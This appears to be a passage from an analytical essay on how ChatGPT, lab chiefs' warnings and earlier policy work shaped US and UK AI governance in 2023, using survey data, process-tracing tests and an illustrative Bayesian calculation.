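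Policy ideas were certainly available before ChatGPT. *Looking through a policy window*, which applied Kingdon's framework to 63 federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020, found minimal attention to focusing events or to indicators of social and ethical problems. Officials had been writing about AI for years without a crisis to respond to. The chip controls, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the British think tanks' proposals on extreme risks were also developed without one. On this view, ChatGPT largely explains the timing of government action, while much of the content came from earlier work.

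Kingdon's framework can be too easy to apply, though, because after almost any policy change a researcher can find an event, a proposal and somebody who was pushing for it. The framework is more useful when evidence could prove it wrong, for example if attention to AI had risen just as sharply before ChatGPT as after it.

### Studies of the 2023 shift

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from American counties, cities and townships, one before ChatGPT's release and one after. The surveys used the same questions and covered 524 officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 in May and June of 2023.

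| Share of local officials who | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Thought so, among Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Thought so, among Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |

These figures avoid the problem Nisbett and Wilson raised, because the officials only had to say what they thought, not why they had changed their minds. Few of them can have had a private demonstration or a visit from Sam Altman, so their views must have shifted because of things that reached the general public. But those things included the Senate hearing and the extinction statement, both in May 2023, and Hatz and colleagues said they couldn't rule out other influences. They also reported that the number of AI-related bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023.

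Research on Britain gives more weight to the warnings. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, found that the government changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis, in which people presented AI as a threat to humanity. If so, the chatbots mattered because of how people interpreted them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) makes the change look less abrupt, because it reports that the government's March white paper put growth ahead of emerging risks but acknowledged that developments like ChatGPT could shift the balance. Ministers had therefore allowed for a change in approach before the visits to Downing Street.

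The same study suggests that the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022 "perhaps anticipating the release of ChatGPT". This is unlikely, because Buchanan traced the controls to research from 2020. Scholars, like officials, can be tempted to connect earlier events to ChatGPT's release.

Other work distinguishes what started the debate from how officials justified their plans. Ulnicane, in *Governance fix*, traced the major controversies over governing generative AI to ChatGPT's launch. But according to EUI's *Frontier AI power and the public interest*, the officials behind that autumn's international initiatives emphasized the rise of frontier AI, which they thought had brought humanity to a turning point. Both accounts can be right, since a chatbot that made the subject popular in January might no longer have been enough to justify a summit in November.

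*Game changer*, an analysis of congressional testimony and AI manifestos from 2023, found sharp divisions in the Washington debate among several groups that favoured technology and several that stressed rights. Press coverage doesn't settle whether the media influenced politicians or the other way round. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the debate in Sweden, cites earlier research on how politicians and influential media shape each other's priorities. Politicians' interest in ChatGPT could therefore have partly caused the heavy coverage of it.

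### Testing three claims

Researchers use process tracing to test a claimed cause of a single event by asking what evidence that cause should have left, and in what order. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, complained that researchers often invoke the method without applying it rigorously. BetterEvaluation's *Process Tracing* sets out four tests, which differ in how much an observer learns from finding or not finding the evidence.

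| Test | If the evidence turns up | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The claim becomes slightly more likely | The claim becomes slightly less likely |
| Hoop | The claim survives, but so may its rivals | The claim fails |
| Smoking gun | The claim gets strong support | The claim becomes somewhat weaker |
| Doubly decisive | The claim holds and its rivals fail | The claim fails |

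A suspect's presence in town on the night of a murder is a hoop test, because he must have been there to be guilty, but so were thousands of innocent people. Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports an explanation, but its absence doesn't rule the explanation out. Doubly decisive evidence confirms one explanation and rules out the others. BetterEvaluation notes that it is rare, and there is none for any of the three claims below.

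**The demonstration made AI a priority for Biden.** This claim passes the hoop test only if the demonstration came before AI became a priority. If Diamond was right that AI was already a priority in the West Wing, the claim fails for the White House as a whole. It could still hold for Biden alone if his staff cared about AI before he did, but his reminder to his aides suggests that he already shared the priority. No smoking gun, such as a new instruction from Biden soon after the demonstration, has come to light, and Prabhakar's memory of Biden's growing urgency is only a straw in the wind.

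**ChatGPT's public success made AI a priority for Biden.** The timing fits, since Diamond's outside adviser and Buchanan both described the government's wider interest in AI as new. The claim also requires that public interest reached the White House, and it did, through reporters' questions, Congress and the pressure that Alondra Nelson recalled. The claim therefore passes two hoop tests, but so does a rival explanation, which is that Zients became chief of staff at almost the same time and pushed the work along.

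Britain helps to separate the influence of Zients from that of ChatGPT. Zients had nothing to do with British policy, and the British government turned to AI risk within months of the American one, so both countries probably responded to something they shared. ChatGPT is the best candidate. But British ministers were still joking about ChatGPT in April, so its success alone can't have made them afraid. The American claim is probable but unproven without a dated note from early 2023 showing that somebody put AI on the president's schedule because of the public reaction.

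**The lab chiefs' warning produced the UK summit.** For this claim to be true, the chief executives must have given a warning, or at least discussed one, and the joint statement confirms that existential threats came up. Sunak must also have decided on the summit after they spoke. The claim passes this hoop test if Sunak's account of the meeting is right and fails if TIME's is, and the evidence doesn't settle which is right.

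Sunak recalled in 2026 that he told his staff the day after the meeting that they had to do something. A note from 25 May recording this would be very strong evidence that the meeting prompted him to act, but a recollection from 2026 is only modest evidence. The claim is stronger if it covers just the decision to hold a summit, because Sunak was already interested in AI before the meeting. It is also compatible with the claim about ChatGPT's success.

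### What Diamond's sentence is worth

*Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* (2014) describes these tests as drawing informally on Bayesian logic, the rules for revising a probability given new evidence. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates this with Diamond's report that the priority came before the demonstration.

Even odds that the demonstration set Biden's priority mean that, among 200 hypothetical White Houses that all staged the Springsteen session, it did so in 100. If a reporter would write that AI was already a priority in 15 of those 100 and in 60 of the other 100, the report would appear in 75 White Houses. The demonstration set the priority in 15 of those 75, so the report would lower the probability from 50% to 20%.

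The 15 may be too low. White House aides like to say that the president was already on top of a subject, and they might have told Diamond so even if the demonstration had been decisive. He could also have got the order wrong, as he did with the extinction statement. Suppose the report would appear in 40 of the 100 White Houses where the claim is true. The report is then only 1.5 times as likely to appear if the claim is false as if it is true. The probability that the claim is true falls only to 40%, because it is true in 40 of the 100 cases where the report appears.

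Prabhakar's testimony, by contrast, supports the claim that the demonstration set the White House's priority. If her remark about urgency were twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the 20% would rise to 33% and the 40% to 57%. A factor of two is probably too high, since she was talking about urgency rather than priority and didn't separate the demonstration from everything else that spring. Her account and Diamond's also aren't fully independent.

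The result therefore depends mostly on how likely aides were to say that AI was already a priority when it wasn't, which outsiders don't know. More interviews would have the same problem. It would be much more informative to compare the date of the demonstration with a calendar showing when senior officials began meeting on AI several times a week.
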